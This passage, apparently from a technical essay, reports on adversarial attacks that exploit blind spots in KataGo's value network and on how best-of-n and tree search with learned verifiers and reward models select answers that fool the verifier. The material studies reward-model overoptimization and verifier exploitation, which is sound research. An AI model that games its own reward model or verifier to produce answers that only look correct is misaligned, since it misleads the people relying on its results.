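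The researchers trained two more attackers against the final KataGo without giving them access to the versions in between. One started from the early adversary that did not yet use rings, and it learned to capture rings. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the fully trained ring-building adversary, and its win rate fell from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096.

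These attackers used 600 visits per move, slightly more than KataGo's 512, so they might have won because they searched more. To check, the researchers reduced the attackers' visits. With 64 visits, these two attackers and the gift attacker each still won at least 55% of games against KataGo at 512. With no search, they won between 13% and 29%.

The 81% attacker's trap helps to explain the sharp fall. The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring partly out of "bamboo joints", pairs of stones with a gap between them, which are normally hard to cut. The attacker then threatens to cut one. KataGo fills the gap, and the attacker captures the whole ring on its next move. The capture comes immediately after the mistake, so a moderately larger search should find it. The ninth attacker's strategy, by contrast, still worked when KataGo used over a hundred times as many visits as in training.

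Tseng and colleagues also compared how much extra search helps KataGo against attackers and in ordinary games. As a baseline, they had KataGo play a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits, and measured how quickly KataGo's win rate rose as it used more visits. KataGo needed a larger increase in search to reach the same win rate against the strongest attackers than against the copy. Against the gift attack and the bamboo-joint attack, KataGo's win rate rose at least as quickly as it did against the copy.

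In all these tests, the attackers generally won less often as KataGo's visits increased, so there is again little sign that KataGo's search exploits its own value errors. The attackers have learned to exploit some errors that the search fails to correct.

### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

The KataGo networks in these experiments are mostly convolutional. In each layer, a point on the board receives information mainly from its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. This is why Wu suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. If the network adds each stone's liberties to a running total passed from stone to stone, the total is correct for a chain without a loop but too high for a ring, where the same liberties are added again.

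Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, would not cause this problem, because a few layers can process the whole shape at once and it appears in nearly every game. Wu put the chance that this explanation is broadly right at over 70%. If it is, another kind of network might do better, although Wu said at the time that a transformer might or might not.

Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a 16-layer transformer and trained it from scratch by self-play. A transformer lets distant parts of the board exchange information within a single layer. They estimate that the program plays at about the level of the best humans at 65,536 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

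The original ring-building adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits, although it had never played against a transformer before. Even this low rate is notable against such a strong player, because the adversary loses to amateurs. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program with a ring capture at that setting.

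For comparison, the researchers trained a small convolutional program in the same way. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the attack did not depend on the type of network. Both programs became vulnerable early in training, and further training improved their play but did not reduce the vulnerability.

The researchers also composed a ring position on an 11-by-11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, the program correctly lowered its estimate to 1.7%. With the ring intact, the estimate fell to 6.5% at 2,048 visits, so a modest amount of extra search was enough to overcome the network's error in this position.

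A deeper transformer might still do better. This one had about 29 million parameters and took 563 GPU-days to train, under 2% of the computation used to train the December 2023 KataGo network. Tseng and colleagues also cite another group's network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It was less prone to error on a set of ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but it still got some wrong.

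### Rare positions and short blind spots

The transformer's losses show that the weakness does not require convolution. Double counting is still a possible cause, since a transformer could learn the same faulty shortcut if the shortcut gave the right answer in nearly all its training games. The losses are a reason to look more closely at the other half of Wu's explanation, that self-play contains very few useful examples.

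Wu estimates that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional tournaments, a notable case occurs only once every few years. A counting method that fails on rings would then be right more than 99.9% of the time, and the network would gain little in training from learning a more complicated one. This fits well with the early effect of the added positions, which changed many of KataGo's evaluations even though they were used in only a few tenths of a percent of self-play games.

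In the nine-round experiment, 18% of the training games were against a player that builds rings, and the final KataGo still lost to a new version of the attack, so rarity alone does not explain why the repairs failed against new attackers. One reason may be that each attacker supplies many examples of only one or two kinds of ring. Wu has pointed out that ring positions vary in many ways at once, including the size of the ring, the space inside it and the liberties of every group around it. A network that learns a few combinations of these features may not learn the rest.

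The experiment cannot show whether the problem was too little variety in the attacks or too little training. All nine defences together added only about 2% to the original network's training steps. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a secure program, if researchers can find more efficient ways to generate them.

They also suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness. A program that plays only against copies of itself never faces an opponent that evaluates rings differently, so little in its training leads it to explore them. Training against a varied population of players might help, but they did not test this.

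Wu explains the gift attack differently. Its shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the superko rule has no effect. The network appears to have learned that the shape is harmless, and its evaluations of the attack positions hardly change when the superko rule changes. Wu describes this as a blind spot of only two or three moves, in both the network's choice of moves and its evaluations.

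More search should remove a blind spot that short, and the gift attacker's win rate does drop sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine's failed attempts to carry out the attack by hand are consistent with this. The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to find the reply, which becomes harder to arrange as its search grows. The attack was also easy to defend against through training, perhaps because it involves one specific shape.

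The fault behind the gift was older than the December 2023 network. The attacker that exploited it did badly against other versions of KataGo, but Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions. The attacker had probably learned to lead only one version into them. An attacker can therefore have a low win rate against a network that has the error, because it cannot steer the game to the right position.

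With rings, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. An attacker can therefore respond to a larger search by setting a longer trap, as the attacker trained against a program using 131,072 visits seems to have done. But the bamboo-joint attack shows that a ring capture can also follow the mistake soon enough for search to prevent it. The number of moves between the mistake and its punishment predicts the effect of more search better than whether the attack uses a ring.

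### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network targeted in a published attack dates from May 2024. That same month, KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. Training has continued since then, and the program was still improving in May 2026, according to its release notes.

In the summer of 2026 the project also released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These claims are about ordinary positions and do not settle how the new networks evaluate rings. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that switching to transformers would remove the weakness by itself, but that program was smaller and much weaker.

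Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo by two games to one in a widely reported match in July 2026. KataGo's loss appears to have had nothing to do with rings. Shin lost the first game heavily, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. His win in the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

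Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, puts the value of this handicap at about 17 points. By that estimate, KataGo gained more than 12 points on Shin during the second game but still lost. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that Shin began the third game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning. KataGo again reduced the lead, but not by enough to win.

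The time limits also favored Shin, who had five hours for each game plus 30-second extra periods. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not search while Shin was thinking. Winning was still not easy, since KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals at the same handicap. But a player who starts ahead can win by keeping most of the lead, even if the opponent makes no serious mistake.

Shin reportedly followed this strategy. In the third game, Shin avoided fights and secured territory, then took a decisive lead by attacking at move 80 and turning the resulting influence into points. In the second game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated opening that fills much of the board early and leaves the opponent less room to catch up. Early versions of KataGo misplayed this opening until the project added positions from it to the training games, but according to the newspaper,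 Shin chose it to save space. The newspaper also describes a difficult middle game in which Shin at one point expected to lose.

Neither account of the match mentions the signs of the ring attack, which are the capture of a large ring and a sudden collapse from near-certain victory. KataGo's value head may still have misjudged some position, as it could in any game.

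## Choosing the best of many answers with a learned verifier

KataGo's search sometimes looks far enough ahead to correct a mistake by its value head. Best-of-*n* can't correct its verifier's mistakes this way, because a larger *n* only gives the verifier more finished answers to rank. Several studies have measured how the quality of the chosen answer changes as *n* grows.

### A decline after 400 solutions

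Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about 400 solutions per problem on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems they released with their work. A language model with 6 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and a verifier of the same size ranked them. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell beyond the peak because the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search.

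They inferred this from the shape of the curve and did not report inspecting the winning solutions. Two of their other results fit the explanation. Pairing a large solution-writer with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse, which suggested to them that the verifier often relies on fairly coarse heuristics. They also chose the final answer by a vote among the highest-ranked solutions, which can let sound solutions just below the top outvote a few overrated ones. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

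### A large reward model in place of the truth

Measuring such a decline precisely takes the true value of a great many answers. For tasks like following instructions, the true value is a human judgement, which is expensive to collect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a network stand in for the humans. They worked with reward models, which are verifiers that learn from comparisons between two answers to predict which one people would prefer. The experiment had four steps:

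1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the truth. Whatever score it gave an answer counted as that answer's true value.
2. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels.
4. A language model wrote *n* answers to each instruction, the proxy chose one, and the gold model scored the choice.

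As *n* grew, the proxy's score for its choices kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers fitted the gold score with the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here *R* is the improvement over an average answer, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The variable *d* measures how strongly the system selects. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers is from that of answers sampled without selection. For best-of-*n*, KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms.

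The formula describes a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2. The KL divergence is then 4, which corresponds to about 147 answers.

| Answers (*n*) | KL | *d* | True improvement *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, the first ten answers bring most of the improvement, and the improvement would not return to zero until *n* reached about 24 million. An experiment that stopped at 1,000 answers would show a drop of only 5% from the peak, which noise could easily hide.

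Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000. They then tested it on a new experiment with up to 60,000 answers, and it predicted the results well. The value of β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies withstood more selection. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When a larger language model wrote the answers, the average answer was better and selection added less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

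The researchers attribute the decline mainly to the proxy's errors on answers unlike those in its training data, because strong selection favours such answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. If the proxy's errors were only well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but would not fall.

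Treating the gold model's scores as the truth makes measurement cheap and consistent, because the model can score every answer and any disagreement between the two scores counts as a proxy error. But the gold model predicts human preferences imperfectly, so the experiment cannot establish that people would like the chosen answers less. An answer that both models overrate counts as a good one. The gold and proxy models shared an architecture, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to real use. With human judges, the decline might begin earlier.

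### The amount of preference data

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design on a larger scale to study how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues had also varied the amount of data, but found no clean pattern in how α and β changed with it.

This time a reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold scores, which were treated as the truth. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and learned from *M* comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. The researchers generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached at any *n* they tried.

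According to their law, the true improvement grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *K* is the KL divergence. When the system chooses among few answers, *K* is smaller and the improvement grows with √*K*, which is Gao's *d*. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, choosing among more answers no longer helps because the comparisons contain too little information. More comparisons raise this limit very slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling it requires quadrupling log *M*, so a developer with 600 comparisons would need 600⁴, or about 130 billion.

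The peak scores fit this pattern closely. For the smallest proxies, trained on noiseless labels, a curve in √log *M* had an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A curve in log *M* did almost as well at 0.990, while √*M* and *M* reached 0.803 and 0.571. For the two larger sizes, √log *M* predicted significantly better than log *M*. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels for the 0.6B and 1.7B proxies, they found the same trend with a slightly looser fit. The evidence that peak scores grow very slowly with *M* is therefore stronger than the evidence that they follow √log *M* specifically.

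A developer cannot use the law to calculate exactly where to stop. Choosing among 8,192 answers gives a *K* of 8.0, so the law, read literally, would predict no benefit from more than about 3,000 comparisons. Yet the peaks followed the curve up to 300,000. The full theorem multiplies *M* by a fraction that reflects how much comparisons on some prompts reveal about other prompts, and the researchers do not estimate that fraction.

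Aouad and colleagues see their law as an explanation of the initial rise that Gao and colleagues measured. After that rise, the true value falls without limit in Gao's formula but levels off in Aouad's, √min(log *M*, *K*). The proof that a system can reach the predicted level uses an ideal proxy, whose score is the expected true value given the data. Selecting harder on such a score cannot lower the expected true value. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured show that trained networks fall short of this ideal. The new fits concern only the height of the peak, so they don't show how the curve behaves beyond it.

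### Mathematics problems with an answer key

When problems have an answer key, experimenters can check solutions against it instead of using a model to stand in for the truth. Lightman and colleagues tested two verifiers, a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome verifier, on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark much harder than GSM8K. When the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, the system solved 78.2% of the problems, and overall accuracy had not declined up to that point. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than a majority vote. On the easiest fifth of the problems, its accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, which the researchers attribute to wrong solutions that it scored highly. The PRM's accuracy on the same problems did not fall.

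Most of the PRM's training data came from wrong solutions that it had scored highly. In each of ten rounds, the researchers generated new solutions, found the wrong ones that the current PRM scored highest, and asked people to label the steps in those solutions. Best-of-*n* would otherwise be likely to choose these solutions. The researchers retrained the PRM between rounds. In smaller experiments, they estimated that selecting solutions this way made the labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

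The main comparison does not show whether the PRM did better because it learned from labels on individual steps or because it trained on harder examples. In a smaller experiment, verifiers trained on the same solutions with different kinds of label, and those given step labels still did clearly better.

The PRM still made errors that search could exploit. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution did not account for Bob then having two balls of the colour Alice moved, so it gave 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the PRM did not detect the mistake. The range of *n* is also narrow when measured by *d*. Choosing among 1,860 solutions corresponds to *d* = 2.6, and a peak at *d* = 3 would not appear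 until *n* reached about 22,000.

With other verifiers, performance levels off sooner. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, kept increasing as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. But in tasks without an automatic checker, majority voting and reward models stopped improving after several hundred samples.

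Whether accuracy rises or falls with the number of sampled answers, *n*, can depend on the verifier, even on the same benchmark. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports that on 500 MATH problems, accuracy with a general-purpose 7B model as the judge was 53.0% at *n* = 32 and 51.0% at *n* = 128, a drop small enough to be due to chance. With a 4B model trained as a verifier, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.0%.

### Tests that wrong programs can pass

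Verifiers that are not neural networks can also accept wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its output. A language model writes programs until one passes. They used the limited tests from two coding benchmarks as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether programs were actually correct.

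One task was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution that converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker language models produced such false positives more often. Some of them could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for verifiers that give only a yes or no. Suppose each answer is correct with probability *p*, and the verifier passes correct answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability *f*. A single answer is then both correct and accepted with probability *a* = τ*p*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, its chance of success with *N* answers is

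(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the share of passing answers that are correct, which more sampling does not change. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The table shows the results for a verifier that passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones.

| Chance that one answer is correct | Success with 10 answers | Success with unlimited answers |
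|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 63% | 92% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but on the hardest problem ten out of eleven accepted answers are wrong. This is why Stroebl and colleagues found that the false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts, even though the attempts are independent. Models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so the programs that pass later come mostly from hard problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) likewise argues that in mathematics an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false positive.

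In this setting, extra attempts never reduce the share of problems solved, because they matter only for problems where no program has passed yet. They can still reduce the net benefit if wrong programs do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and tried different penalties for a faulty one. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation. The false-positive rate rose much more gradually for some model families than for others, and the researchers could not find a reason.

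*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) isolates the effect of random errors by starting with a perfect grader for GSM8K and reversing some of its verdicts at random. When the grader chose among 32 answers, accuracy was 77% with no verdicts reversed, 53% with 10% reversed and 29% with 30% reversed. With half reversed, accuracy was 21%, no better than picking an answer at random. A grader that checked only the answer's format also reached 21%. The number of answers stayed at 32, so the results don't show how the loss of accuracy changes with the number of answers.

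### When a verifier should overrule a vote

A majority vote uses no learned score, and it cannot pick a correct answer that only one solution reaches when the other solutions agree on a wrong one. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, studied when a verifier should overrule the vote. Small language models (4 to 12 billion parameters) wrote four solutions to each problem. When the answers differed, a verifier judged the solutions without seeing how many votes each answer had.

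The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a majority vote, in percentage points. JEEBench contains harder problems than the other two benchmarks.

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the solutions, with a checklist | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, with the same checklist | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, judging freely | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |

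The loss on JEEBench could be due to chance, but the other two losses are statistically significant. Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference using odds. In their GSM8K development data, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time, while an answer with one vote was correct 9.7% of the time. The odds that the majority answer was correct were therefore about 32 times the odds for the lone answer. Choosing the lone answer is justified only if the checker approves correct solutions more than 32 times as often as wrong ones.

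The ratio for gpt-oss-120b on GSM8K was 47.5. For the small models checking their own work, it was 1.6, too low to justify overruling any vote that was not tied. A model that checks its own solutions can repeat the mistakes it made when writing them, and these models often did. In one problem, a worker earns $4 for each mowing of a lawn after the first four. The checker quoted this condition correctly and then approved a solution that included pay for every mowing.

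Half of the test problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to validate by solving them correctly. It also beat the vote on the unaltered problems, by 2.8 to 13.2 points depending on the benchmark and method. The researchers did not test how well gpt-oss-120b would do by solving the problems itself, which may be the better use of a stronger model. With only four solutions per problem, the study provides little evidence about selection at large *n*.

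Self-checking can also help. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found sustained improvements when they scaled up random sampling and had Gemini 1.5 Pro verify its own responses. The two findings are compatible because Gemini 1.5 Pro was more capable than the small solvers and did far more checking.

### Why some curves rise and others fall

When a very large number of possible answers to one problem are ranked by their learned scores, best-of-*n* typically chooses from about the top 1/*n* of the ranking. As *n* grows, accuracy keeps rising if correct answers become more common toward the top. It levels off if their share stays constant, and it falls if the very top contains a larger share of wrong answers than the region just below it.

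*ROC-N-Reroll* proves that the accuracy of best-of-*n* on a problem depends on the shape of the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass, as the passing score changes. A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers ranks all accepted answers equally, so accuracy levels off as *n* grows. A verifier that gives more detailed scores can do better or worse, depending on whether its highest scores are its most reliable.

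At *n* = 1,000, the selected answer usually comes from the top few tenths of a percent of the ranking. Lightman and colleagues focused training on wrong answers in that region, which may be why their PRM still performed well at large *n*.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares two verifiers on the same programming task. With a verifier that ran each program, the true score of the chosen program rose steadily with the number of candidates *n*, reaching 0.831 at *n* = 2,048. With a learned verifier, the score it gave the chosen program also kept rising, but the true score peaked near *n* = 512 and then fell to 0.104. The steady rise with the first verifier shows that there was no shortage of good programs, so the decline came from the learned score.

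An accuracy curve averaged over many problems also depends on how hard they are. On an easy problem, a few attempts almost always include a correct answer, so generating more mainly adds chances for a wrong one to outrank it. A hard problem may take a thousand attempts to produce its first correct answer. Accuracy can therefore fall on easy problems while the average still rises, as it did for Lightman and colleagues' outcome verifier. This may also help explain why accuracy peaked at 400 solutions on GSM8K but was still rising at 1,860 on MATH, although the MATH verifier was also much stronger.

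## Step-by-step search guided by process reward models

Unlike best-of-*n*, beam search and tree search discard most solutions before they are finished, so a wrong score can remove every path to the right answer.

Pruning can still be worthwhile, because it stops mistakes from accumulating. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the language model gets each step right 80% of the time. A complete solution is right only 11% of the time, and at least one of four independent solutions is right 37% of the time. If the model instead writes four versions of each step, and a perfect scorer picks a correct version whenever there is one, the complete solution is right 98% of the time. Both methods produce about the same amount of text.

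An imperfect score adds risk at every step. If it ranks a wrong version above the correct ones at 5% of steps, the search succeeds only 59% of the time. Generating more versions of each step can't raise this above 60% unless the score's error rate falls, and it lowers the success rate if the larger set includes more overrated steps. Plain sampling has no such ceiling on its coverage, the chance that at least one solution is correct, which is 60% with eight independent solutions and 97% with 32.

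### Plain sampling overtakes search

Yu and colleagues observed this kind of crossover with two models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and 500 MATH problems. They guided the search with either a PRM that scored step correctness or a value model that predicted future success. The PRM was trained on Math-Shepherd, an open dataset of automatically generated step labels. The value model was trained on 50 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, or 100 to each MATH problem, labelled only by their final answers.

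At each step, the beam search generated eight continuations of every partial solution it had kept, then cut the total back to the original number. A search that kept 32 partial solutions therefore chose among 256 candidates at each step and finished with 32 complete solutions. The researchers compared its coverage with that of 32 independent solutions and repeated each experiment three times.

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search initially beat plain sampling, but it had lost that lead by the time the number of solutions reached 16. At 32 solutions, it trailed plain sampling by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH. Search guided by the value model trailed by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH, where plain sampling took the lead at only four solutions.

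The table breaks down the MATH results for DeepSeekMath, showing the search's coverage minus plain sampling's coverage in percentage points. For the last two rows, the researchers left problems of that level out of the training data for both the language model and the verifier.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
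| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the value model, the deficit at 32 solutions grows with each difficulty level and is larger still on unfamiliar problems. The pattern is less regular with the PRM. Its deficit is around 40 points from level 3 upward and changes little when the level 5 problems are unfamiliar. Easy problems also leave less room for a gap, since almost any method will solve most of them within 32 attempts.

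The search generated about eight times as much text as plain sampling for the same number of finished solutions, so some of its early lead came from extra computation. But coverage as a measure favours plain sampling unless the right answer is easy to recognize afterwards, as with a formal proof that a computer can check.

Coverage also depends on how varied the solutions are. Solutions that survive a beam search often share their early steps, so 32 of them give fewer independent chances of success than 32 separate solutions, and even random pruning would lose some coverage. Beam search's lower coverage at 32 solutions therefore shows that the scores were not accurate enough to make up for this loss, but it does not by itself show that the search favoured overrated steps.

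### How the correct paths were lost

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs in which the value model kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They completed each candidate 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the correct answer. A search could fail because the language model generated no valid candidates at some step, or because the value model discarded all the valid ones. The second cause accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the language model and the problems.

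These percentages cover only the value model, although the researchers expected language models to fail to produce valid steps about as often under a PRM. On very hard problems, the test may also attribute too many failures to the score. Suppose all 64 candidates have the same 1% chance of leading to the right answer, so no choice among them is a mistake. With 16 completions each, at least one of the 56 discarded candidates will almost certainly count as valid, but there is a 28% chance that none of the eight survivors will, in which case the test would record a pruning failure.

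Two other experiments come closer to testing for exploitation because they changed only the number of candidates. In one, the search always kept eight paths but generated more continuations of each. The extra candidates did not improve coverage on MATH or on held-out level 5 problems, and sometimes reduced it. Every run finished with eight solutions, so plain sampling's advantage on coverage doesn't explain this result.

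The other experiment tested only the first step, with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the verifiers became only slightly better at keeping one, stopped improving or got worse. Where they got worse, the search was choosing first steps from a part of the ranking where overrated candidates are more common, as best-of-*n* does with complete solutions beyond its peak.

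### Tree search against best-of-*n*

A fairer test of pruning compares its final answers with those from using the same PRM to rank complete solutions. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) makes this comparison with one language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the PRM released for it. The table shows each method's average accuracy over 23 sets of problems and the total amount of text it generated.

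| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 |
| One path kept, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| One path kept, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 paths kept | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

At least one of the eight sampled solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, averaged in the same way. A perfect judge choosing among those solutions would therefore have scored about seven points higher than best-of-8, but no tree search recovered those points. Beam search generated two and a half times as much text as best-of-8, and MCTS almost eleven times as much. Search that kept a single path, with six candidates per step, generated less text than best-of-8 and was about a point less accurate.

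Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree, even if that means returning to an early one. It finished an answer only 53% of the time, which explains much of its poor result. Cinquin and colleagues also tried a method that kept sampling new steps until a higher PRM score no longer seemed worth the extra sampling. This reached 70.5% or 71.4%, depending on how heavily they penalized sampling, so finding higher-scoring steps did not produce better answers.

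The test used 23 sets of problems but only one language model and one PRM, and the average gives every set equal weight regardless of size. Two sets appear from their scores to have only 14 questions each, so a single answer in either moves the overall average by 0.3 points. The 0.8-point gap between best-of-8 and beam search is not statistically significant. MCTS trails best-of-8 by 1.5 points entirely because of one set of science and engineering questions, on which it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-8. On the other 22 sets, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. The results are good evidence that tree search was not worth the extra computation here, but they do not show that it made the answers worse.

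Cinquin and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the PRM's unreliable scores on unfinished solutions. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on problems unlike those in GSM8K and MATH, the source of the PRM's training data. They describe the PRM as less reliable at greater "reasoning depth", but they measured a decline with distance from the end of the solution, so its scores are least reliable on early steps.

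Even a perfect estimate of the chance of success would correlate less with the result early on, when the language model can still go right or wrong, so the lower correlation on early steps doesn't prove that the PRM makes larger errors there. Tree search still has the least information when it makes its first and most consequential choices about which paths to discard. The version of MCTS in this study partly avoids the problem by completing each path it explores and using only the PRM's scores for finished solutions.

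### Easy problems and hard problems

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-*n* using PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, and a PRM that estimated how likely a partial solution was to lead to a correct answer. They divided 500 MATH problems into five equal groups by how often the language model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. They gave both methods the same budget of 4, 16, 64 or 256 generated solutions and measured the accuracy of the final answer.

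With small budgets, beam search did clearly better than best-of-*n* overall. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at larger budgets it often did worse. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget increased, while best-of-*n* did not. Beam search was consistently ahead on the third and fourth groups, and neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

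Some of the selected solutions had repetitive, uninformative steps at the end, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues suggest that on easy problems the PRM is mostly right, so further search mainly amplifies any irrelevant features it has learned to reward. On harder problems the language model rarely produces a correct solution unaided, so guidance can help more. Lookahead search did worse than the other methods at the same budget. This is weaker evidence of exploitation, because looking three steps ahead takes four times as much compute, so the search can consider only a quarter as many candidates.

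This seems to contradict the finding of Yu and colleagues that search loses most on hard problems. Much of the disagreement arises because they measured coverage (whether any candidate answer is correct), while Snell and colleagues measured accuracy (whether the returned answer is correct). Suppose a language model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts. At least one of 32 attempts is then correct 81% of the time, but a verifier might pick out a correct one only 30% of the time. Suppose also that a beam search has a correct answer among its final candidates in 50% of runs and returns one in 40% of runs. Its accuracy is then 10 points higher than that of best-of-32, but its coverage is 31 points lower than that of plain sampling. On an easy problem, coverage is close to 100% with either method, so it would not reveal the kind of accuracy decline that Snell and colleagues saw.

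When each method produces only one solution, coverage and accuracy are the same, and the two studies' results look much more alike. In the first and third columns of the table by difficulty, search helps most on problems of medium difficulty and little on the hardest. The studies also define difficulty differently, since that table uses MATH's own labels rather than the language model's success rate. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise concludes that the best way to use computation depends on the language model, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem.

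### The same search with two scores

These studies differ in score, search width and comparison all at once. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) kept the search the same and changed only the score. They ran three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic.

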